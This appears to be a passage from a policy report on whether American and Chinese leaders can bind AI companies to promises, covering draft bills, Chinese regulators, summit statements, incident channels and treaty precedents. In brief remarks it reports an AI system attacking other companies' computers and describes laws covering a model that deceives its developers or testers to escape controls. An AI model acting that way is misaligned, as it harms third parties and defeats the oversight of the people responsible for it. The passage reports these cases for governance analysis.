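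Congress could supply the missing powers. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), in the newsletter Transformer, compares three proposals that were before Congress in early December, none of which had become law. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would do so without binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get the government's approval before releasing an advanced model. A president could use that power to hold back releases across the industry, though companies might still train models and use them internally. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, comes closest to limiting the sector, because it would let the government restrict how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would start 18 months after passage,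 so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin in about July 2028, six months before Trump leaves office.

A power to block models would also leave each president free not to use it. The MONITOR Act might let Trump keep a promise to China by refusing approvals, but the next president could grant them under the same law. Congress would bind the country more firmly by writing the limit into the statute, for instance as a maximum amount of computing power. A later president would have to get a new law through both houses to raise that maximum, which would give China some warning. But AI changes quickly, and a number Congress chose in 2027 might be badly wrong by 2029.

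## What China's leadership can order AI companies to do

Chinese officials have given companies orders that would be hard to imagine in Washington. They stopped what would have been the world's largest share sale two days before trading began, and they made Meta undo a takeover that it had apparently completed. But each order blocked one transaction or punished one company. To keep a promise about AI, China's leader, Xi Jinping, would have to restrain a whole industry for years. Many people assume that he, unlike an American president, could do this with an order, but no published Chinese rule limits how large a model a company may train.

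### Registration before a public launch

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, wrote most of the country's binding AI rules. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) identifies three as the most concrete: a 2021 regulation on recommendation algorithms, 2022 rules on deepfakes and other synthetic content, and 2023 rules on generative AI, which took effect on 15 August 2023. A company must now pass a security assessment and register before it offers the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion, which in practice includes nearly every chatbot.

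The assessment largely tests what the model will talk about. Under a technical standard of February 2024, the company writes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95 percent of a sample. The company also writes at least 500 questions that the model should answer, on subjects such as Chinese politics and history, and the model may refuse no more than 5 percent of those. Matt Sheehan explains in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* that the CAC built this system to protect existing controls on online content. Over about the past two years, the CAC and its subordinate bodies have begun to cover other risks, including AI-enabled cyberattacks and loss of human control.

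Baidu, the search company, presented its chatbot, Ernie Bot, on 16 March 2023 but had to wait for this approval and could not open it to everyone until 31 August. Approval has since become routine, and the CAC had registered 302 services by the end of 2024. Companies also limit their services before anyone orders them to. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that some major platforms suspended human-like role-play agents while they worked out what newer rules required.

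This gives the CAC a power over public releases that no American agency has. But the 2023 rules exempt research and development that a company does not offer to the public, so a Chinese developer can train a model and use it internally without registering it.

### Pressure on owners and executives

The Communist Party also works inside companies. Chinese law requires firms to let Party members organise, and most large technology companies have a Party committee. The state can buy a "golden share", a small stake that comes with special rights. In April 2021 a firm took 1 percent of a Beijing subsidiary of ByteDance, which owns TikTok and develops AI models, and gained one of the three seats on the subsidiary's board. The firm was part-owned by a fund that the CAC had helped to set up. Outsiders do not know whether the director in that seat has ever blocked anything.

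An earlier case, at ByteDance, is easier to interpret. On 10 April 2018 the broadcasting regulator ordered the company to shut down a popular joke app. The next day the founder, Zhang Yiming, publicly apologised and promised to strengthen Party work in the company and increase its content reviewers from 6,000 to 10,000.

The CAC's power over data is harsher. Didi, a ride-hailing company, listed its shares in New York on 30 June 2021. Within four days, the CAC had opened a security review and ordered app stores to remove Didi's app. The company left the New York exchange in June 2022, and the next month the CAC fined it 8.026 billion yuan, about $1.2 billion. New users could not sign up again until January 2023.

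Securities regulators can stop a listing. Ant Group, the payments company founded by Jack Ma, was due to start trading on 5 November 2020. Ma had criticised financial regulators in a speech on 24 October, and on 3 November the Shanghai Stock Exchange suspended the listing. The Wall Street Journal reported that Xi had made the decision. If so, this is the clearest case of China's leader personally commanding a technology company. Regulators then made Ant restructure, and in July 2023 they fined it 7.12 billion yuan.

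The most recent case involved an AI company that had already moved abroad. In December 2025 Meta announced that it was buying Manus, an AI agent company with Chinese roots and headquarters in Singapore. China's commerce ministry opened an assessment on 8 January 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Office of the Foreign Investment Security Review Mechanism issued prohibition decision*). On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, prohibited the purchase and told all parties to withdraw. Manus's website already described the company as part of Meta (Associated Press, *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus*, 2026). Manus executives reportedly could not leave China freely during the review (The Online Citizen, *China blocks Meta's US$2B Manus acquisition amid intensifying AI rivalry*, 2026), which may explain why Beijing's ruling was effective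 against a firm in Singapore. By September Manus was independent again under its original founders (TechNode, *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses*, 2026).

Zhou (2026), in *The Meta-Manus deal*, says this was probably the first publicly reported ban on a foreign takeover in China's AI sector under the 2021 review rules. China's foreign investment law makes such decisions final. Anthropic could take the Pentagon to two courts, but Meta had no comparable way to contest the order in China.

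### The draft export controls of October 2026

The commerce and science ministries keep a list of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. In August 2020, while President Trump was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, the ministries added personalised recommendation algorithms to the list. ByteDance said it would comply, and any buyer who wanted TikTok's algorithm then needed Beijing's approval as well as Washington's.

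On 16 October 2026 the two ministries proposed to add 40 more technologies, 23 of them in AI. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) counts 14 bans and 26 restrictions across the whole list. Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, summarises an explanation of the AI items from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster:

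- Companies could not export models trained on China's "core data", and would need a licence for models trained on "important data", whatever their size.
- They could not export agents built mainly for defence, core government work or critical information infrastructure. Other agents would need a licence above a set level of performance.
- The list includes AI chip design and the high-speed links that join chips into large clusters.
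- For large models the catalogue sets thresholds of 10²⁶ training operations, 2 trillion parameters, or a place among the ten most capable models in the world.

The first of those thresholds is also the reporting threshold in Biden's 2023 order. In the Chinese draft, it would determine whether a company may send a model abroad, but the company could still train the model.

The exemptions are wide. Foreigners could still use a restricted model through a website, an app or a programming interface. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers falls outside the controls, and that open-source exports would get simplified licensing. The ministries therefore could not use the catalogue against models that developers have already published, but they could use it against future ones.

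The public comment period closed on 15 November, and the ministries had published no final list by early December. Exporters have had to register certain transfers since 16 October. On 22 October, Yuyuan Tantian announced that two leading developers, DeepSeek and MiniMax, had registered and obtained "open-source and overseas licensing rights". Neither company immediately confirmed this. If it is true, the ministries have started by granting permission quickly, but nobody yet knows how they would treat a model that worried them.

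### Where command runs short

Several agencies share authority over AI, and some of them compete. The CAC regulates what the public can use. The NDRC has coordinated AI policy since 2023, but Sheehan notes that the leadership never announced this role and outsiders cannot tell how well it works. In April 2026, the industry ministry and nine other agencies jointly issued rules on ethics reviews (Geopolitechs, *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*). The Carnegie Endowment (2024) traced the rules on algorithms and deepfakes to mid-level officials, academics, journalists and researchers at technology companies, who argued over them for years. Xi could overrule any of these people, but he would depend on them to turn a promise into rules, and American negotiators would have trouble finding the right people. Sheehan thinks the Chinese officials best placed to talk to Americans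 often have little real power.

China also has no general AI law that could contain a lasting limit. The national legislature included such a law in its work plans for 2025 and 2026, but Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* notes that no official draft has appeared.

Local governments often have money at stake in AI companies. In March 2025, state-backed investors from Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu put money into Zhipu, now also called Z.ai, one of the leading developers of open-weight models. A city that owns part of a developer could lose money if Beijing stops the developer's next release. *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, 2024) argues that local AI laws, like the national rules on generative AI, do more to help the industry than to protect the public.

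Beijing appoints provincial leaders and can usually make them obey, but a ban on computing is hard to enforce across a whole country. When the central government cracked down on bitcoin mining in 2021, the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated that China's share of the world's mining fell to zero that July. By January 2022 the estimate was back to about a fifth, apparently because miners had carried on in secret. A cluster large enough to train a frontier model would be much harder to hide than a bitcoin mine, though small clusters that adapt or run existing models would not be.

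China's leaders also have economic reasons not to restrict AI companies. According to Sheehan, the gap with the United States that ChatGPT revealed in late 2022 made them rethink a two-year crackdown on technology companies. In July 2026 officials were again discussing tough measures, and they talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models. RANE (2026), a risk-analysis firm, reported that officials might also limit funding for AI start-ups. The October draft did not restrict foreign access through apps and programming interfaces. Also in July, Xi gave a speech that promoted open-source AI and called for new laws and risk monitoring (Trivium China, 2026). He may well want both, but if China promised Washington that it would stop publishing strong models, it would lose one of its main advantages abroad.

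The CAC's registration system covers only services for the public, not military AI. The armed forces answer to the Central Military Commission, a Party body that Xi chairs. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted an early version of Llama, Meta's open-weight model, for intelligence work. They did not need a Chinese company's help or, in practice, Meta's permission. Xi has the authority to forbid such projects, but he would have to rely on officers to tell him about them, as Gorbachev relied on the managers of the biological weapons programme. The civilian officials who would negotiate with Washington might know less than he did.

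Beijing also cannot recall the Chinese open-weight models that people abroad have already downloaded. Stanford HAI, a university institute, describes these models as spreading around the world.

### Two governments, compared promise by promise

| Promise | A US president | China's leadership |
|---|---|---|
| Delay a model's release to the public at home | Can ask, but has no general power to order it | The CAC can withhold registration |
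| Keep a new model's weights from going abroad | Export rules generally exempt published weights | The ministries could refuse a licence if the draft becomes final and covers the model |
| Stop a company from training a model | No clear legal power | No published rule, but probably enough pressure to stop a large company |
| Limit military use of AI | Can order it | Can order it |
| Withdraw weights already published | Cannot | Cannot |

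China's leadership has the advantage in the first three rows. Its advantage in the third is the least certain, because nobody has publicly documented a case in which Chinese officials, for safety reasons, stopped a company from training a model. The cases of Ant and Didi suggest that a large developer would obey such an order without asking which law applies, because its chief executive could be barred from travelling and the company could lose its listing and its main product.

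### Easier to deliver, harder to check

Some people, including Kissinger and Allison, assume that Xi can make commitments on behalf of Chinese companies. Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns for limits on AI, goes further in *The Hopium Wars* (2024), where he expects each government to stop its own companies from building AI that nobody can control, because losing control would harm that government too. If he is right about Beijing, a Chinese promise to do so would be credible because Beijing would already want to keep it, just as Kennedy already wanted to remove the Jupiter missiles when he promised to do so.

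Others doubt that Chinese leaders' power to command companies makes their promises reliable. In September 2015 Xi told President Obama that China would not steal trade secrets by hacking for commercial gain. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, said China was "well beyond the bounds" of that agreement. Angela Zhang's book *High Wire* (2024) describes a cycle in Chinese technology regulation in which top leaders signal a hard line, agencies compete to enforce it, the economy suffers, and the leaders relax their stance. They could drop a limit on AI in the same way, without a vote or court case that would warn Washington. Sheehan favours talks but expects each country to act mainly for its own reasons, and thinks that "We do X because you've promised to do it too" is unlikely.

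The doubters have the better case on promises about training. If an American developer broke a limit, its staff might expose it, a rival might complain, or the evidence might come out in a lawsuit. Chinese developers have staff and rivals too, but China's press and courts are much less free to publicise what those people know. The informal pressure that makes Chinese companies obey also leaves little for a foreign government to examine, since officials can stop a training run or allow it to resume with a phone call.

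A promise about releases would be easier to check. American researchers can download Chinese open-weight models and test them, so they would soon notice if a company published one above an agreed capability level. But if Beijing kept its strongest models unpublished, as Washington might ask, Americans could study them only through whatever access the companies sold, and would learn nothing about models kept for internal use.

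Gorbachev addressed a similar doubt by letting inspectors into Soviet missile bases. For AI, Chinese and American companies would both have to show foreigners their data centres and training records. Even the Carnegie Endowment (2026), which proposes closer contact, is far more cautious. It suggests that the two sides compare how they organise "red teams", testers who try to make a model misbehave, with clear limits on what each side shares.

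## What heads of government have promised about AI so far

American and Chinese leaders have made at least five promises to each other about AI since November 2024. Soldiers and officials could carry out most of them, and none yet requires companies to do anything.

| When and where | Promise | Where it appears | Who has to carry it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024, Lima | Humans keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | Separate statements by both governments | The two armed forces |
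| September 2026, Washington | The governments hold a dialogue on AI | Separate statements by both governments | Officials |
| September 2026, Washington | The governments set up a channel for AI incidents | Separate statements by both governments | Officials, who depend on companies for information |
| November 2026, Shenzhen | Humans stay involved in military decisions that use AI | An American television interview, but not China's official account | The two armed forces |
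| November 2026, Shenzhen | The two countries develop "minimum guardrails" for AI | Trump's remarks to the press, but not China's official account | Unclear, but probably companies |

### Nuclear weapons, November 2024

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, two months before Biden left office. Both governments announced that they had affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. American and Chinese officials had held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva that May. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the results of this diplomacy modest and the Lima statement the most significant of them.

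The promise resembles a promise not to fire a missile, because each leader keeps it by not handing a decision to software. Both men commanded the forces concerned. The promise also required no change in policy from Biden, because his government's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review had already required a human "in the loop" for every action critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

The statement does not cover AI that only informs the decision. If an early-warning system that used AI wrongly reported incoming missiles, the president would still make the decision, but would have a few minutes to decide whether to believe the warning. Neither country can inspect the other's software to see how much it influences such a decision. The leaders also did not sign a treaty, so Biden's successors have no legal duty to keep his promise.

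### Washington, September 2026

When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed that their governments should hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The first session took place in September, shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes China's commerce ministry as saying that the session took place during a round of trade negotiations.

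Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that the National Security Council and the State Department led the American side in the 2024 talks. Trade negotiators now coordinate AI issues for both countries, according to a Fudan University analysis that cites Reuters. The analysis describes this as an advantage because the trade teams meet often, but predicts that the talks will lean towards trade matters such as export controls. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who worked on the incident channel before the summit, has no authority over AI developers or the armed forces.

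After the summit, each government published its own version of what they had agreed. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" with its next exchange "by November 2026", while China's State Council announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" with its next exchange "in November 2026". The White House also said that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese text kept "AI". These differences are small, but without a single signed text, neither government can show that its version is correct.

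Both versions include a channel for AI incidents. It was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

Trump had ruled out new limits before the talks began. On the day of the summit, 24 September, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that "That is China's position also" (Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026)). Xi's tone that day was different. He spoke of a shared responsibility to keep AI "always under human control", which The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) took as a sign of some openness to boundaries. But Xi did not propose a specific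 limit either, so Trump may have been right that China was not asking for one.

Trump did not want to commit American companies, so this does not establish that a president cannot. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, told ABC News that both governments want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together" (*Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026). She attributes the difficulty to what the leaders want, but a president who did want limits would still face the legal obstacles described earlier.

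### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. In a speech nine days earlier, Bessent had said he expected the two sides to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). American officials can share only what companies tell them or what government testers learn from tests that the companies agree to.

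Trump and Xi have at most agreed to write some AI rules later. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that "we didn't get into the definition". The article also quotes him as saying the same day that he opposed strong regulation and "won't allow that". The next day he told reporters at the White House that he and Xi had agreed to develop the guardrails together, according to RIA Novosti's *Трамп сообщил о договоренности с Си Цзиньпином о мерах безопасности в ИИ* (2026).

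The Chinese account is even less detailed. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. The two sides also agreed to draw up an "action plan" for their relations in general. The article does not mention guardrails or any agreement on military AI.

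The account of the agreement on military AI comes from Bessent, who described it on CNBC on 20 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two versions he gave. In one, humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the other, "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

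Suppose a general orders an attack with 500 drones, and each drone picks its own targets. The attack satisfies Bessent's second version because a human launched it, but it breaks the first if choosing a target counts as a military decision. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which does not always mean that a person approves each target. The first version could therefore require Trump to change American policy, while the second probably would not. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon also fought to remove Anthropic's ban on using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare, which makes the first version harder to believe. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

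Even so, both leaders could keep this promise by giving orders to their own armed forces. The promise has no written text. If Trump and Xi sign one when they meet at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, the wording will show which version they meant, or whether Xi accepts that he agreed to either.

The dialogue was due to meet again in November. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen summit would advance it, but neither government appears to have announced a second session by early December. The leaders' conversation may have counted as the November meeting. If so, the dialogue has yet to meet outside the trade talks and the summits.

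### How a warning would reach the other government

The American press compared the incident channel to the Cold War "red telephone". The 1963 hotline linked two governments whose own forces held the weapons, but an AI incident will often begin inside a company. Before one government can warn the other, several people have to act:

1. Someone at the company notices that a model has done something dangerous, or that someone has stolen it.
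2. The company judges the event serious enough to report.
3. It tells its own government.
4. Officials decide whether to warn the rival government.
5. Officials on the other side take the message and know what to do with it.

The September agreement covers only the last two steps, and only partly. Two months later, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

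The United States relies mostly on companies' goodwill for the first three steps. No general federal law requires a developer to report a dangerous incident with its model. California's SB 53 does, but the report goes to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which is allowed but not required to pass it to the federal government. A company normally has 15 days to report, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Bessent wants prompt warnings, and 15 days is a long time to wait for one about a self-spreading cyberattack.

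The law also defines an incident narrowly. It covers a loss of control or a theft of model weights that kills or injures someone, catastrophic harm, and a model that deceives its developer to escape controls in a way that clearly raises the risk of catastrophe. Nobody is known to have been hurt when OpenAI's system attacked Hugging Face and Modal Labs in July 2026, so SB 53 probably didn't require OpenAI to report the attack unless the system had also deceived the company in that way. A Chinese company with a similar system would still have wanted to know about it.

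Companies also have a reason not to report flaws in their own models. After the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic in June 2026, a developer might wonder whether reporting a flaw would get the model taken offline. Companies would probably report more if the law protected them from punishment for incidents they disclosed promptly, but the government would then have less power to punish carelessness.

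China requires faster reporting of cybersecurity incidents. Under rules that took effect in November 2025, most network operators must tell the authorities about a serious incident within four hours, and operators of critical infrastructure must do so within one. The rules were written for attacks, outages and data leaks. They would cover a model that broke into another company's computers, but perhaps not one that deceived its testers inside a laboratory. The Chinese government would also be free to keep what it learned secret, as the Soviet government did after the anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk.

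In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war. The agreement named the type of event, set the timing and made notification a duty. The September agreement left out such terms, and Washington and Beijing have so far published nothing as specific for AI.

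A working line between two governments doesn't help if one of them won't answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, the US defense secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, who declined the call. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) rightly emphasizes that the two governments "need a habit of talking" before a crisis comes.

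### When companies sign too

Leaders who don't control AI companies can ask the companies to make promises. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Britain and South Korea announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies signed. Four more joined later. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to state in it what level of risk it would consider intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the model's risks below that level.

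On paper this went further than anything Trump and Xi have agreed, because it included a promise to stop development. Zhipu, a Chinese developer, also signed, although China's government did not sign the leaders' declaration at the same summit. But each company set its own threshold, and nobody could penalise a company that missed the deadline. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted 12 companies with published policies in March 2025. All 12 were among the 20 companies that had signed by then. The other eight, including every Chinese signatory, had no published policy.

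Companies can also rewrite their frameworks. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its framework allowing it to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The clause was a sensible precaution for a company in a race, but it made OpenAI's promise depend on what its competitors did.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security comes closer to filling the gap in the incident channel. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on 9 November 2026. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

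When a company signs, the promise also comes from the people who control the model and would be first to learn that something had gone wrong. The signature gives employees, customers and journalists a public standard to quote if the company falls short. Courts and regulators might be able to use it too. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that deceives consumers about its own practices, and has done so over broken privacy promises. Shareholders can sue a listed company that misleads them about something important. Both would struggle with a promise to test "where appropriate", since the company could argue that testing had not been appropriate.

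The Call itself gives the other signatories no such remedy. France can already rely on the European Union's AI Act, which requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models on the European market to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The Act allows fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so in Europe it does more than the signed Call to make companies report.

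The alerts might not reach the United States and China, which set up the incident channel, because neither signed the Paris Call. OpenAI could keep its promise by warning only the other signatories, and Washington could then tell Beijing only if OpenAI or one of the signatory governments passed the warning on. Google and Meta did not sign either, so the Call would not cover a dangerous incident at either company.

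## How treaties have bound private industries

A government can bind companies to a treaty without their consent by passing a law to carry it out. The Chemical Weapons Convention opened private chemical plants to foreign inspectors in this way, and the Montreal Protocol made private companies stop producing chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The Convention came into force more than four years after countries began to sign it, and the Protocol in less than sixteen months.

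### Foreign inspectors in chemical plants

Arms control rarely touched private industry before the Chemical Weapons Convention. *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, cites the inspection of missile factories under the INF Treaty as a rare exception. But chemical weapons are hard to separate from civilian business. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used in ballpoint-pen ink and is also one step away from mustard gas. FindLaw's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* explains that an ordinary chemical plant can quickly switch to making weapons, so inspectors who visited only military sites could easily miss cheating.

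The United States took seven years to get from signature to inspection:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 13 January 1993 | The United States signs the treaty |
| 24 April 1997 | The Senate consents, by 74 votes to 26 |
| 25 April 1997 | The United States ratifies, four days before the treaty takes effect |
| 21 October 1998 | The implementing act becomes law |
| 25 June 1999 | President Clinton orders the Commerce Department to write rules for industry |
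| 30 December 1999 | Commerce publishes the rules |
| Spring 2000 | International inspectors visit the first private American plants |

Getting the Senate's consent took more than half of this time. President George H. W. Bush's government signed the treaty a week before he left office, and Republican opponents, led by Jesse Helms, held it up under Clinton. For almost eighteen months after ratification, the United States was required to give other members declarations about its chemical industry but had no law to make companies supply the information. The Commerce Department then took another fourteen months to publish its *Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations* (1999).

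The chemical industry supported the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, its main American trade group, advised the negotiators, pressed for rules to protect confidential information and lobbied the Senate to consent to ratification. The association's members did not make chemical weapons, and they stood to lose business if the United States did not join. According to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, countries in the treaty had to stop trading one class of chemicals with countries outside it after 28 April 2000. The association estimated that American firms could lose up to $600 million a year in exports.

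### What the 1998 act requires

The treaty sorts dangerous chemicals into three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 includes sarin and mustard gas, Schedule 2 includes thiodiglycol, and Schedule 3 includes phosgene, which industry uses in large quantities to make plastics. Companies that handle more than set amounts of these chemicals must declare what they make, use or trade. The implementing act (reprinted by the Federation of American Scientists as *U.S. Chemical Weapons Convention Implementing Legislation*) exempts weak mixtures, such as those with less than 10 percent of a Schedule 2 chemical. The government estimates that about 3,000 American manufacturers of other organic chemicals have to report only summary figures for each site.

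An inspection of an American plant goes like this:

1. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, the treaty's inspectorate, picks a site and notifies the State Department, which should tell the owner within six hours.
2. The owner may consent or refuse, "for any reason or no reason".
3. If the owner refuses, the government asks a judge for a warrant. For a routine visit, it has to show that the treaty covers the site and that the inspectorate chose it properly. For a "challenge inspection", which another member requests because it suspects cheating, the government needs evidence of a probable crime.
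4. An FBI agent goes in with the inspectors. The act bars staff of the environmental and workplace-safety regulators from coming along, presumably so that companies need not fear a fine for something else.

Inspectors normally may not look at a company's prices, finances or research data, and they may not send samples abroad for analysis. If an inspector leaks a trade secret, the company can sue the US government for compensation. A company that obstructs an inspection faces a fine of up to $25,000 a day, and the people responsible can go to prison for a year. Anyone who makes a chemical weapon can go to prison for much longer.

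Congress also weakened the promise in the act, which lets the president refuse any inspection that may threaten national security, although the treaty gives members no right to refuse a challenge inspection. This conflict is untested because no member has ever used a challenge inspection, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). The best-known breach of the treaty was by a government, Syria's, which used chemical weapons after joining.

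In the 1990s, American drug companies lobbied against adding inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention to protect their trade secrets, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) reports that the United States rejected a proposed verification method on similar grounds. Biological research is also harder to inspect than chemical production, so the companies' opposition may not have been decisive.

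### The ozone treaty

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were once common in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 scientists proposed that CFCs might destroy the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light, and in 1978 the United States banned them in most sprays. DuPont made about a quarter of the world's supply, according to GESDA's *We Solved the Ozone Hole Problem 40 Years Ago*. According to Dialogue Earth, the company identified a substitute in 1976 and patented a way to make it in 1980. DuPont still continued to oppose international limits.

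In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and the next year DuPont publicly supported international limits on CFCs. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) argues that DuPont was following its commercial interests, because CFCs were becoming less profitable and worldwide limits would create a market for more expensive substitutes. Limits in the United States alone would have helped its foreign competitors. *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner, 2005) credits the industry's change of position with helping the Montreal Protocol succeed.

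The Montreal Protocol, which restricts chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), opened for signature on 16 September 1987. The US Senate approved it the following March with no votes against, and in August 1988 the Environmental Protection Agency published limits on each American company's production. The treaty came into force on 1 January 1989. Industrialised countries had to cut their use of CFCs to 20 percent below 1986 levels by 1994 and 50 percent below by 1998, according to the Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol*. Restrictions on trade with non-members discouraged companies from moving factories to countries outside the treaty. Members later agreed to faster cuts and a full ban, and every country had joined by 2009.

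The Montreal Protocol took effect much faster than the Chemical Weapons Convention, partly because Congress had given the EPA power in 1977 to regulate substances that might harm the ozone layer, so the agency did not have to wait for an implementing act. Only five American companies made CFCs. The protocol also needed just 11 ratifications, from countries that together accounted for two-thirds of CFC use, while the chemical treaty needed 65.

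Two other reasons would not carry over to AI. DuPont could sell a substitute, but a developer that gave up training more capable models would have nothing equivalent to sell. The ozone treaty also relies on countries to report their own figures, without foreign inspectors. Governments could accept this because a rival that secretly made refrigerants would gain money but no military advantage.

### Five steps from a treaty to a company

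Governments first have to define the regulated activity so that companies know whether the rules cover them. A treaty definition usually binds only states, so a legislature has to put it into domestic law. No statute can settle every detail about every plant, so a regulator has to write further rules and collect declarations from companies. Companies may declare falsely, so someone has to check the declarations, and checks deter cheating only if a company that is caught loses more than it gained.

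| Step | INF missiles | Chemical plants | CFCs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Define the activity | Ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Chemicals on three schedules, above set amounts | A list of CFCs and related chemicals |
| Pass domestic law | None needed to command the armed forces | The 1998 act | The Clean Air Act, amended in 1977 and 1990 |
| Create or choose a regulator | The Defense Department | The State and Commerce departments | The EPA |
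| Inspect | Foreign inspectors at bases and factories | Foreign inspectors, with consent or a warrant | National checks only |
| Punish | Military discipline | Fines and prison | Fines and prison |

The order to destroy the missiles went from the leader to a ministry and then to the armed forces, which held the missiles and destroyed them. Private industry was involved mainly during inspections, when the Soviet team in Utah watched a plant owned by a contractor, Hercules. An order to a chemical company has to pass through a legislature, a regulator and sometimes a court, and each can delay or weaken it. But a law stays in force after a leader leaves office. Bush signed the chemical treaty, Clinton turned it into law, and American companies still have to admit inspectors.

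### Draft treaties on AI

The most detailed published draft agreement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Barnett and Scher work. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a worldwide halt to the development of AI far more capable than humans at every mental task. It cites the 1998 act and the Clean Air Act as precedents for binding private companies.

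The draft would ban any training run that takes more than 10²⁴ calculations, and American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve any run above 10²². By the estimates the draft cites, DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, took about four times the maximum. Owners would have to register any group of AI chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, and keep the chips in monitored buildings.

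| Who would have to obey | Main duty | American law it would need | What inspectors would check |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI developers | Stay below the training limit | An act that sets the limit and the penalties | Code, training data and chip activity |
| Data centre owners and cloud companies | Register chips and admit inspectors | An act like that of 1998 | Numbers of chips, power use and network traffic |
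| Chip makers | Account for every new AI chip until a monitored site installs it | Export law for foreign sales, and probably a new act for domestic ones | Factories and shipments |
| Researchers | Stop work on more efficient training methods | A new act, which would face challenges on free-speech grounds | Interviews and changes of job |

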